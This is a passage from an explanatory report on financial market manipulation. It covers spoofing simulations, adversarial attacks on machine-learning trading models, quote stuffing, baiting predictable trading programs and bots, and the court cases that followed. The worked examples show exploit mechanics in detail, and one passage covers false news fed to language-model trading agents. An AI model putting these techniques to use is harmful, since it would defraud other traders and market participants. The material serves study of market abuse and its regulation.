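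The spoofer posted a false order to buy 200 units and tried to sell one unit for more than its estimated value. It did best by asking 10 ticks above that value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. It made fewer sales in illiquid markets, but it earned much more from each and did more harm to the learners.

Gu and colleagues identify two reasons why liquidity helps. The market maker's sell orders, packed closely around the true value, give the learners evidence against the false demand. They also compete with the spoofer's sell orders, so a learner that does bid too much will often buy from the market maker, whose price is lower.

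Liquidity also helps the spoofer, because the market maker's buy orders stand in front of the false ones and protect them from trading. In the formula, liquidity reduces both D and h, but in these simulations the fall in D mattered more. Speed also helped the spoofer more in liquid markets. Updating its orders about three times as often raised its earnings by 35% in the most liquid market and 13% in the least liquid.

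The earlier *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a spoofer as a single decision-maker trying to increase the value of a portfolio. According to Gu and colleagues, it reached the opposite conclusion, that liquidity favours spoofing because trades go through more quickly. The spoofer's genuine order does go through more quickly in a liquid market, but the model used a fixed environment with no other traders, whose beliefs might be harder to change in a busy market.

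The criminal cases show that spoofers can make money in both heavily and thinly traded markets, as Sarao did in the E-mini market and Mingran Wang did in receipts.

### How far a displayed order moves the price

Simulated traders react as their designers decide, so a comparison with real traders is useful. Using the Nasdaq data described earlier, Nandi and colleagues measured one-second price moves in half-spreads and found that the imbalance predicted sizeable moves for Intel and Microsoft but almost none for Apple, Amazon and Google.

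Much of this contrast comes from measuring price moves relative to half the spread, which was half a cent for Microsoft but several cents for Apple. In cents, the predicted rise when the order book goes from balanced to having only buyers varied less, from 0.13 for Apple to 0.24 for Microsoft.

These amounts are all small. The false order for 300 lots in the earlier example raised the imbalance from 0 to 0.6. At Microsoft's rate, that increase predicts a rise of about 0.14 cents per share within a second, or $7 on a sale of 5,000 shares. The two-cent jump assumed in that example is about fourteen times as large. After ten seconds the predicted rise reaches roughly 0.6 cents, or $30, but the spoofer must leave the false order exposed for that long.

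A false order in a real market might achieve even less, because a signal can predict a price rise without causing it. Suppose good news about Microsoft makes many investors want to buy. Some post limit orders, which raises the imbalance, while others buy immediately, which raises the price. The imbalance predicts the price rise, but the news caused both. A spoofer can raise the imbalance without any news, but the price will then rise only as far as other traders respond to the false orders.

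Nandi and colleagues isolated that response using ABIDES, a simulator in which 1,116 trading programs together determine the price. Once a minute, a test program displayed buy or sell orders, recorded the price over the next few seconds, and then cancelled the orders. The researchers then subtracted the price change in an otherwise identical run without those orders. In the table, a size of 1 means the quantity normally available at the best price.

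| Size of display | Distance behind best price | Change in imbalance | Price move after 1 second (half-spreads) | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 tick | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 tick | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 1 tick | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 5 ticks | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

For small displays near the best price, the effect after one second was about the size predicted from the Intel and Microsoft data. But a display six times as large moved the price hardly any further, so formulas that multiply the imbalance by a fixed rate overstate what a very large false order can earn. A display five ticks away from the best price had almost no immediate effect.

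Deception may not be the main cause of these price moves. In each cycle, other programs traded between five and nine lots against the displays near the best price, but less than one lot against the distant display. A buy order that absorbs other people's sales supports the price whether or not it misleads anyone.

These results differ from Byrd's, although both studies used ABIDES. Byrd found that larger false orders did more damage, up to a limit, and that their distance from the best price made no difference within the range tested. The most likely explanation is that Byrd's market included ten traders that specialised in reading the imbalance, while Nandi and colleagues list no traders of that kind. The effect of a false order depends heavily on which traders use the imbalance, and outsiders rarely know how many programs in a real market do.

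### Attacks on trained models

The simulated victims so far all followed strategies that people had written. Many trading firms instead use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data. These models can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. Researchers first studied adversarial examples mainly in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model misidentify a picture.

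Anyone can alter market data directly by placing an order, whereas an attacker who wants to fool a camera must usually alter a physical object and hope that the change shows up in the image. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) explored attacks through orders in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, using 2019 order-book records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. They trained three kinds of model to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

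For each hundredth of a second, the models received a single number, the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the quantity at each. In the small example book, this average is $10.011. Adding the false order for 300 lots at $9.98 lowers it to $9.992, although nobody has traded and no quoted price has changed. An attacker can therefore shift the models' input without changing the best bid or offer.

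Goldblum and colleagues wrote a program to search for additional orders that would make a model's prediction wrong while limiting the cost to the attacker. The researchers also looked for patterns of orders that would work in many conditions, because an attacker cannot know future prices. The models were vulnerable, and the search rediscovered strategies that human spoofers already used.

The experiment has limits. It used simple models that the researchers had built for the test. These were right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, although profitable models are often only a few percentage points better than guessing. The attacks also ran on recorded data, so other traders could not respond to the new orders.

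Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, objected that in a heavily traded stock the order book may change completely before an attacker has finished placing the orders. Their own attack avoids the order book by assuming that a hacker or a dishonest broker can alter the price data on its way to the victim.

The researchers calculated a single small distortion from 120 samples of past prices, then added it to later data not used in the calculation. It misled three neural networks that predicted prices five minutes ahead, including in tests where the attacker did not know the details of the target model. Such an attacker places no orders and so cannot lose money on them, but must break into a data feed or already control one, whereas a spoofer needs only a trading account.

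Later research has moved from numbers to text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies language-model traders that receive false information as news. It warns that many agents acting on the same story could push up a price without any false orders. However, its test on historical data left out the effect of the agents' own trades on prices, so it cannot show how many agents this would take.

### What makes a program exploitable

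A program is easiest to exploit when it estimates the price from something that others can change cheaply and has little other information to check it against. This probably explains why Byrd's imbalance traders lost so much while the learners in the study by Wang and colleagues lost so little. The learners also read the order book, but they had their own information about the asset's value. As they collected more of it during a session, the effect of the false orders tended to fade.

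The price error also depends on the other traders' strategies. In markets where learners outnumbered the traders who ignored the order book, the error tended to grow for much of the session. Each misled learner raised its bids, and the other learners treated those bids as further evidence of demand. Where most traders relied on their own valuations, their orders pulled the price back.

A program can also read the order book more selectively. Wang and colleagues found that learners got most of their useful information from the best bid and the best offer, and lost little by ignoring one of the levels behind them. When learners could choose to ignore a level where false orders were likely to stand, spoofing no longer significantly reduced traders' total gains. The spoofer could move its orders further back, but orders there had less effect.

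Wang and colleagues also tested an exchange that hid the best one or two price levels on each side of the order book from everyone. This made spoofing less profitable and left ordinary traders better off when the asset's underlying value was fairly stable. When the value was very volatile, those traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from protection from spoofing.

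## Quote stuffing: flooding the systems that read the market

Quote stuffing can harm even traders who would not be misled by a false order, because every message takes time to process. An exchange must record each new order and cancellation and publish it on a data feed, and everyone who follows the feed must update their own copy of the order book. When messages arrive faster than any one of these systems can process them, they form a queue.

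### How a queue builds up

Suppose a trading firm's computer can process 20,000 messages a second and normally receives 12,000, which is a realistic load. In *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, Gao and Mizrach (2017) counted an average of 298 million messages a day on Nasdaq's most detailed data feed in 2016, or about 13,000 a second during trading hours.

Another trader now sends 9,000 orders and cancellations in half a second, which raises the flow to 30,000 messages a second. The queue grows by 10,000 messages a second until the burst ends, then shrinks by 8,000 a second.

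| Time since the burst began | Messages waiting | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 2,500 | 0.125 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds (burst ends) | 5,000 | 0.25 seconds |
| 0.75 seconds | 3,000 | 0.15 seconds |
| 1 second | 1,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 1.125 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The delay is the number of waiting messages divided by 20,000. At the worst moment, the firm sees prices a quarter of a second old, and it needs more than a second to catch up. The first 4,000 messages of the burst only use up spare capacity, so larger bursts cause disproportionately longer delays. A burst of 18,000 messages in the same half-second would cause a delay of 0.7 seconds, nearly three times as long.

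The sender's computer can keep up because it recognises its own messages and discards them with little processing. But if the queue forms inside the exchange rather than in the receivers' computers, the sender is delayed too and gains no advantage unless it gets its data by a faster route or makes its profit in another market. A quarter-second delay matters little to a language-model agent that checks prices once a minute, though a seller might flood the agent with offers or text instead.

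### What the sender might gain

The simplest aim is to slow down rivals. If two firms trade on small price changes, the one with up-to-date data will get the good trades.

A trader could also use a burst to hide genuine orders. Someone buying a large holding in small pieces does not want other programs to notice the pattern, and thousands of short-lived orders might obscure it, even from a rival with unlimited computing capacity. This tactic would be hard to detect in public data, which usually do not show who sent which order.

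The third possible gain comes from making one market's prices out of date relative to another's. US shares trade on many exchanges, and a public system, the Securities Information Processor (SIP), combines their quotes into a national best bid and offer. Fast traders buy data directly from each exchange and calculate the best prices themselves. If a burst delays the public system, they know the new price before everyone who depends on that system. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019) describes traders with fast connections using such a delay to buy at the old price. If a share has risen from $10.02 to $10.04, buying 5,000 shares at the old price saves $100.

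Firms can profit from such delays without causing them. In January 2017 the SEC fined Citadel Securities, a large market maker, $22.6 million over two programs that handled small investors' orders. According to Gao and Mizrach, the programs exploited differences between public prices and the more accurate prices in direct feeds.

Outdated prices can also defeat a firm's own safety checks. Nasdaq's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2021), a settlement with Citadel Securities, describes such a failure on March 3, 2020. After the US central bank announced an interest rate cut, prices changed so quickly that the firm fell behind in processing them. Its pre-trade checks compared customers' options orders with outdated quotes and let them through, and some traded at clearly wrong prices. The exchange later cancelled six trades and adjusted the prices of ten. Nobody had attacked the firm,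 but a deliberate flood of messages could weaken a check in the same way.

### How common the bursts were

Bursts of orders and cancellations were widespread in the years around the Flash Crash. In *Quote Stuffing* (2016), Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness found that more than 74% of US-listed securities had at least one such burst during 2010. During periods of intense quoting, trading costs and short-term volatility were higher and liquidity was lower. The typical order also became smaller and stayed in the book for less time.

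Gao and Mizrach examined about 7,000 securities on Nasdaq from 2008 to 2016, minute by minute. They looked only at messages from fast traders, which they identified by orders that followed one another within 50 milliseconds. They counted a burst when three conditions held:

- the number of fast cancellations was at least 30 standard deviations above its average for the same minute over the previous 22 days;
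- there were at least 500 such cancellations;
- Reuters had published no news about the company on that day, the day before or the day after.

By this strict definition, the average number of bursts per day rose from 673 in 2008 to 917 in 2011, then fell to roughly 200 in 2013–2016. A burst on both sides of the order book counted twice. The next table compares the minute after a burst with the same minute on the previous day. The 90th percentile is the level that the most extreme tenth of cases exceed.

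| Measure on Nasdaq | Previous day | After a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Price range within the minute, 90th percentile | 0.43% | 1.11% |
| Spread, median | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| Spread, 90th percentile | 1.21% | 1.55% |

The bursts were on Nasdaq, but spreads and volatility also rose on other exchanges. More surprisingly, trading increased too. At the 90th percentile, trading on Nasdaq was nearly four times the previous day's level. Volume rose even in 98 extreme episodes with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. Google shares had five such minutes on August 11, 2010, each with more than 330,000 cancellations.

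Gao and Mizrach suspect that the bursts of messages were part of a strategy. Volume should have fallen if the messages had simply blocked the market, but it did not. Fast traders' share of volume rose by about 20 percentage points at the 90th percentile, and each additional 1,000 cancellations was associated with 420 more shares of fast trading. But traders can post orders on Nasdaq anonymously, so the researchers could not establish that the firms that gained business had also sent the bursts.

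A real event could explain the whole pattern. If a large investor suddenly starts selling, market makers will cancel and replace their quotes, spreads will widen, and more shares will change hands. The news condition removes some of these cases, but it is crude. It excluded all of Apple's more than 100 bursts, perhaps because journalists write about Apple almost every day. Some of those bursts may have been deliberate, and some bursts that passed the filter may have had an innocent cause that Reuters did not report.

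More messages do not necessarily make prices less stable over the long run. Joel Hasbrouck, an economist at New York University, found no strong trend in the short-term volatility of US quotes between 2001 and 2011, although the number of quotes grew enormously. He also estimated that traders with delays of more than 800 milliseconds got prices about 0.018% worse than faster traders, or $1.80 on a $10,000 trade.

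### Delays that spread to other shares

The clearest sign of congestion comes from how Nasdaq distributed its data. It sent messages about shares through six channels and assigned companies to them alphabetically by trading symbol. Companies with neighbouring symbols usually have little else in common, so message traffic for companies in the same channel should be no more correlated than for companies in different channels.

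Ye, Yao and Gai (2012) tested this in *The Externality of High Frequency Trading*. According to a description quoted in the blog post *Know Thy Model*, they counted the messages for 2,377 stocks in every minute of 55 trading days between March and June 2010, then compared each stock's count with the total for the other stocks in each channel, controlling for market-wide traffic.

Ye and colleagues found unusually strong links between stocks in the same channel. Heavy traffic in one stock could slow trading in others on its channel, but not in stocks on other channels. They consider this consistent with deliberate stuffing, in which a firm floods one channel to delay its competitors. Stocks are grouped alphabetically, so a shared economic cause is unlikely. The pattern doesn't establish intent, however, because ordinary heavy trading in one stock would also use up capacity that others on its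 channel need.

Gao and Mizrach looked for a similar effect on the public price system in 2015 and 2016. On average, an extra millisecond of delay was associated with about 80,000 additional messages across Nasdaq, but with only 268 in a single stock during a burst. This suggests that a small, concentrated burst can delay one stock's public price.

The estimate is less solid than it looks. Gao and Mizrach ran a separate test for each stock on each day it had a burst, and only 11% to 15% of these tests showed a statistically significant effect. The share was 26% to 30% for stocks with more than five bursts in a day. They also measured delay by the longest lag in each minute. A minute with more messages is more likely to include an unusually long lag, so a burst could raise this measure even if the typical delay stayed the same.

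### Quote stuffing and the Flash Crash

Some market observers blamed quote stuffing for the Flash Crash. According to Benefits Canada, Eric Hunsader, founder of the data company Nanex, suspected that fast traders had flooded the New York Stock Exchange to slow it down and profit from price differences on smaller exchanges.

The joint investigation by the CFTC and the SEC did not support this explanation. Two weeks after the regulators published their findings, Berman (2010), a senior adviser at the SEC, gave a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, explaining how they had reached them. Investigators interviewed the traders who had stopped buying. Some had noticed delays in the public data, but most used direct feeds and did not consider the delays a serious problem.

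Many traders had withdrawn because prices were moving so fast that they could not tell whether their data were correct. Bursts of messages might therefore do harm just by making traders doubt their data, though Berman did not suggest that this had happened.

The investigators could not rule out brief episodes of stuffing, because they mostly grouped the data by minute. Berman acknowledged that they might have missed shorter events, and a half-second burst like the one in the example could easily disappear in such data. The evidence against quote stuffing as the main cause of the crash is still fairly strong, because the traders who withdrew gave other reasons.

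### Penalties without proof of intent

Although researchers found hundreds of bursts a day, clear penalties for quote stuffing are scarce. In one case that comes close, several exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, fined Citadel Securities $800,000 in June 2014. According to Nasdaq's later summary, the firm lacked adequate controls to check its orders for accuracy, reject duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size, and monitor the number of messages it sent. The failures lasted from March 2010 to January 2013, as Melin reported in *FINRA Fines Citadel As Documents Reveal Extent of Issue*. The fine was for poor supervision and did not establish that the firm had flooded the exchanges on purpose.

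A burst can start by accident, as in a case at CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges. In 2012 an automated system at the trading firm Susquehanna Government Products began posting quotes for lean hog options with wider and wider spreads. The firm changed a setting to fix this, but the new setting made its quotes for hog and cattle options flicker, a fault the firm had not caught in testing. In March 2014 a disciplinary panel found that the firm had broken the exchange's rules, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action*. The firm neither admitted nor denied breaking them.

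In June 2013, a faulty Citadel server spent about a minute resending E-mini orders that had already traded. The repeated orders increased trading volume and affected the price. CME Group described them as unintentional but fined the firm $70,000 under the same rule as in the Susquehanna case.

Intent is harder to prove in quote stuffing than in spoofing. Coscia's cancellation rules helped to convict him, but in a stuffing burst there may be no clear link between the cancelled orders and a profitable trade. The sender may profit in another stock or on another exchange, perhaps through a different account. Fast traders also often cancel orders almost immediately to protect themselves, according to earlier research cited in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026). Two honest programs that keep improving on each other's prices by one tick can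 produce thousands of messages.

Huge bursts of messages can also follow a single piece of news. The busiest minute that Gao and Mizrach found, with more than 8.2 million messages, came on April 23, 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House. Most of the programs that responded were presumably limiting losses or trading on the news.

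To prove that stuffing was deliberate, investigators would probably need internal evidence like Park's testimony against Coscia. Code that filtered out the sender's own messages would help, as would orders timed to benefit from the delay. A firm would also find it harder to blame a malfunction if it continued after a warning from an exchange.

### Fees, limits and throttles

Exchanges can discourage bursts of messages without proving why anyone sent them. For example, they can charge for messages, especially when a trader's order-to-trade ratio is high. After the Flash Crash, critics proposed a fee on cancellations above a certain rate and a minimum time that orders must remain available, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC Panel Issues Report on May 6 Flash Crash* (2010).

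If an exchange charged one cent for every cancellation, each of the five Google bursts would have cost its sender more than $3,300. But market makers would pay the fee too. With a one-cent spread, a market maker earns about 50 cents on a trade of 100 shares. Gao and Mizrach cite an SEC estimate of 19 cancellations per trade for Nasdaq stocks in 2013, so an average market maker would lose 19 of those 50 cents to the fee. For exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, the average was 69 cancellations per trade, so the fee would exceed the market maker's earnings and spreads would have to widen.

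*What Do We Know About High Frequency Trading*, a review of the research, accepts the case for message fees if excessive messages impose costs on others. It also warns that a message tax may act like a tax on trading, which could lower share prices and raise volatility.

An exchange could charge only traders who exceed a generous ratio, such as 100 cancellations per trade over a day. This would spare most market makers but miss short bursts by busy firms. A firm with 10,000 trades a day could send a million cancellations without paying, enough for more than 100 bursts of the size in the queue example.

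A throttle limits how many messages a firm may send each second, which directly curbs short bursts. With a limit of 5,000 a second, one firm could raise the flow in the example only from 12,000 to 17,000, still below the computer's capacity of 20,000. Two firms acting together could raise it to 22,000, so the limit would have to apply jointly to linked firms and accounts.

Throttles can keep honest traders from cancelling outdated quotes in time when prices move suddenly. A market maker limited to 5,000 cancellations a second would need two seconds to cancel 10,000 options quotes, and faster traders could accept the outdated ones in the meantime. Exchanges can reduce this risk by letting a firm cancel all its orders with a single message. A minimum lifetime for orders also prevents market makers from quickly withdrawing outdated quotes, but it would make spoofing riskier because other traders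 would have longer to accept the false orders.

Markets may not need all of their message traffic. Ye and colleagues studied two technology upgrades that increased trading speeds from microseconds to nanoseconds. Cancellations per trade rose from 26 to 32, but liquidity, trading volume and the accuracy of prices did not noticeably change. A rule that removed only those extra messages might therefore do investors little harm. But a fee or throttle would also affect the cancellations that market makers use to protect themselves.

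## Baiting predictable programs, and when the law calls it fraud

A baiter exploits a program's predictable response to a transaction, and may do so without lying. Judges acquitted the defendants in two prominent cases, one in Norway and one in New York.

### Timber Hill's pricing rule

In 2007 Timber Hill, part of the Interactive Brokers group, used a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. The program kept a buy order and a sell order open for most of the day in several shares that few people traded. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately noticed a weakness in how it set prices. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

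The program raised its buying and selling prices after someone bought from it and lowered them after someone sold to it. A market maker has good reason to do this, since a buyer may know something the market maker does not. But according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the change did not depend on how many shares the buyer took or whether any remained at the old price. Buying ten shares therefore moved the prices as much as buying a thousand.

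The following example uses invented numbers. The program offers to buy or sell up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Trader's action | Program's bid afterwards (kroner) | Program's offer afterwards (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99.00 | 100.00 |
| Buys 1,000 shares at 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buys 10 at 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buys 10 at 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
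| Buys 10 at 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buys 10 at 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Buys 10 at 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sells 1,000 at 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sells 50 at 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

The trader pays 105,075 kroner in total and receives 107,075, a gain of 2,000 kroner before brokerage fees. The 50 shares bought in the five small purchases cost 5,075 kroner and sell for the same amount, so pushing up the price costs the trader nothing.

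A program that adjusted its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded would have been safe from this. If it moved them by half a krone per 1,000 shares, the five small purchases would raise the bid by only 0.025 kroner, and the trader would lose about 550 kroner on the whole sequence of trades.

Larsen and Veiby also used the method in reverse, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying back their shares. They had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader disturbed the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged Veiby over 42 occasions and Larsen over 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. Veiby made 243,000 kroner before fees and Larsen 156,442, an average of a little over 5,000 kroner each time (roughly $1,000 at exchange rates then).

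### An acquittal by three votes to two

The Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and ordered them to forfeit most of their gains. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and on May 2, 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. The published judgment omits both men's names, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identified them.

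Norway's law followed an EU directive that defined manipulation very broadly, covering trades or orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that secure an artificial price. The judges essentially agreed that the trades met both descriptions. Justice Webster wrote for the majority that ordinary speculators try to profit from price movements, but Larsen and Veiby made their small purchases to create one. The trades counted as manipulation even though they were real and the artificial prices soon disappeared. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price need only last one second, in a case where a trader bought 4,350 shares at an artificially low €73 and the price then settled at €80.15.

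The judges disagreed about an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law, for conduct that matches the words of a statute but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Webster pointed out that a large investor who splits a purchase into small orders also gives a misleading picture of demand, and nobody considers this a crime. She gave several reasons for extending the exception to Larsen and Veiby:

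- They had traded openly and given no false information.
- The expert witnesses and many other people in the market regarded the method as acceptable.
- They were small traders whose activity could do little damage. Because they usually left some shares unsold at the old price, other traders had no reason to conclude that this price was too low.
- Timber Hill eventually changed its pricing rule, which made the market more efficient.
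- A firm that automates its trading may decide to accept some losses to people who learn the program's habits, because a better program would cost more. Webster was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to those habits.

Webster had some doubt about this conclusion because the two men clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no respectable purpose. Justice Tønder, who dissented, thought this was decisive. He wrote that a person who set prices so badly would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not correct itself and the people responsible for it had not noticed. This let the two men create artificial prices for months when they should have told the regulator about the flaw. Tønder also doubted that Timber Hill was the only firm affected. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange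 several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

The majority's efficiency argument could excuse almost any attack on a program, since most victims will fix a flaw once it has cost them enough. Its point about adapting to other traders is harder to answer, because anyone who regularly trades against a program will learn something about its behaviour, and a criminal court would have to decide how much of that knowledge they may use.

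### Bait for sandwich bots

A much larger case arose on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people trade digital tokens. Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks. Proposed transactions are often visible before they take effect, and whoever assembles a block can choose the order of the transactions in it. Some bots exploit this with sandwich trades, buying just before another customer's purchase and selling just after it.

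Many of the exchanges on Ethereum are themselves simple programs. Suppose one of them holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and sets its price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars always stays the same. A customer who spent $10,000 would receive 90.9 tokens. A sandwich bot that sees this purchase coming proceeds as follows:

1. The bot spends $10,000 of its own money and receives 90.9 tokens, which raises the price.
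2. The customer's $10,000 now buys only 75.8 tokens.
3. The bot sells its 90.9 tokens at the higher price for about $11,800.

The bot makes about $1,800, and the customer receives 17% fewer tokens. But the bot depends on the customer's purchase going through. If someone else sells 90.9 tokens right after step 1, that person collects the bot's $10,000, and the bot can get only about $8,300 for its tokens. If hardly anyone wants the token, the bot may lose almost everything it spent.

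James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created losses of this kind on purpose. In April 2023 they posted eight transactions that looked like good targets for sandwich bots, and the bots prepared trades around them. The brothers then used a bug in the software that passes blocks between participants, which let them see the bots' trades before the block was final and substitute their own transactions. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they took about $25 million in 12 seconds. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.) In one trade prosecutors described at trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in digital dollars for tokens worth $8.25.

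Like Timber Hill's program, the bots responded predictably to a transaction that someone had chosen to trigger that response. But Larsen and Veiby completed all of their small trades and needed only an ordinary online brokerage account. The brothers also needed the software bug, and their plan worked only if the bait purchases did not go through as the bots expected, so the bait resembled a spoofer's order in this respect.

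### The mistrial and Judge Clarke's ruling

A grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024. The main charge was wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. To prove it, prosecutors must show a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision.

The brothers had made no conventional promises to the bots' owners, so it was not obvious what the false statement was. One possibility came from the brothers' role as validators, the participants who check new blocks and add them to the chain. Prosecutors argued that all validators implicitly promise to follow the system's rules honestly. The cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center opposed this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*.

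The jury heard three weeks of highly technical evidence in the autumn of 2025 and deliberated for three days without agreeing. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7. The jurors had written to her, "Some cried. Many have not slept," according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*.

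On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, which ruled out a second trial. She concluded that no jury could reasonably convict them, even if it took the evidence in the way most favourable to the government, because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation.

Clarke found nothing false in the brothers' transactions and pointed out that they had not traded on a regulated market whose rules banned such behaviour, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported. The brothers had sent false data to the software that passed on the blocks, but the software did not check the data, which therefore "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of the software, but did not think this made it fraud. She described Ethereum as "a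 trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", according to Chowdhary.

The acquittal does not make such schemes legal. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally, or whether they had broken laws they had not been charged under. Other courts may also disagree, since a US trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### Why spoofing is easier to prosecute

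The US anti-spoofing provision spares prosecutors much of this difficulty. It prohibits "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must prove this intent, but not that anyone believed the order or lost money because of it. The provision covers only trading on or under the rules of registered exchanges and similar bodies, so it would not have covered the Peraire-Buenos' bait on Ethereum, even if a jury had decided that they never meant the purchases to go through.

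Prosecutors have also charged spoofers with fraud. Defendants, including Coscia, have repeatedly argued that an order cannot be false while anyone is free to accept it. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in Coscia's appeal, relying on his intent to cancel the orders. The type of commodities fraud he was charged with also did not require a specific false statement.

*United States v. Vorley* was a stricter test, because prosecutors charged two former Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, with wire fraud rather than under the anti-spoofing provision. The traders argued that an order conveys only a price and a quantity, and that theirs were accurate on both. The Seventh Circuit rejected this in 2022, reasoning that an order also implies a willingness to trade, so placing one while secretly planning to cancel it is a misleading half-truth. In 2025 the court again upheld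 convictions for spoofing in precious metals, this time of former JPMorgan traders.

This reasoning depends on what other people in the market are entitled to assume. CME Group's rules require traders to enter orders for the purpose of carrying out genuine transactions, so a trader there can reasonably take an order as a sign of real interest. Clarke found no comparable rule on Ethereum from which a jury could infer a promise.

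Manipulation through completed trades is harder for US prosecutors to prove. Cases that involve only trading, with no false statements, are especially difficult, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). The authorities often struggle to show that a price did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, particularly if the price lasted only briefly.

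Share trading is a partial exception. US securities law prohibits a series of trades that raises or lowers a share's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Larsen and Veiby's small purchases fit this description quite well, because they were meant to make Timber Hill buy at a higher price. The jury in the Avalon case found the defendants liable for a scheme that used real share trades to move option prices.

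Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which replaced the directive behind the Norwegian case, is broader than any of the US provisions. It covers orders and completed trades, and regulators can apply it without proving intent. It also lists algorithmic tactics, including orders that overload the order book or make genuine orders harder to identify. Quote stuffing therefore fits Article 12 much more clearly than it fits the US definition of spoofing.

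| Rule | What the authorities must show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-spoofing provision | An order that the trader intended to cancel before it traded | Registered exchanges, mainly for futures |
| US wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property through a material misrepresentation | Any business that uses electronic communications |
| US rule on manipulative share trading | A series of trades that moves the price, with the purpose of inducing others to trade | Shares and other securities |
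| Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation | Misleading signals or an artificial price, or the likelihood of either | Financial instruments with a link to EU trading venues |

A trader can avoid liability under the broadest part of Article 12 by showing that the trade had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator has accepted. Larsen and Veiby could not have met the second condition, because no regulator had approved their method. The court acquitted them under the unwritten exception, and a court elsewhere in Europe might well decide a similar case differently.

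### Eisenberg and the lending program

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used real purchases to exploit the lending program of Mango Markets, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The program valued each customer's holdings at current market prices and let customers withdraw other people's cryptocurrency using those holdings as collateral.

Eisenberg built up a large position whose value depended on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO heavily on the exchanges whose prices the program used. The token was thinly traded, so his buying raised its price more than tenfold within an hour. This increased the paper value of his position, and the program let him borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against it. The price of MNGO then collapsed, which left the platform with almost worthless security for the loans.

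A jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions for two unrelated reasons.

The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. To connect the case to that district, they had relied on a company in Manhattan whose staff helped identify the manipulation and an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who tried to withdraw funds from the platform. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), neither was enough to show that an essential part of the offences had happened there. The judge did not find that Eisenberg's trading was lawful.

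Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a materially false representation to Mango Markets. The program had received the real price, although Eisenberg's own purchases had produced it. Prosecutors argued that by "borrowing" he implied that he would repay, but the platform had no rule requiring it. goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* concludes that courts will be reluctant to infer a false statement where a platform has no explicit rules. It also suggests that a manipulation charge might succeed without a false statement, if prosecutors bring the case in the right court.

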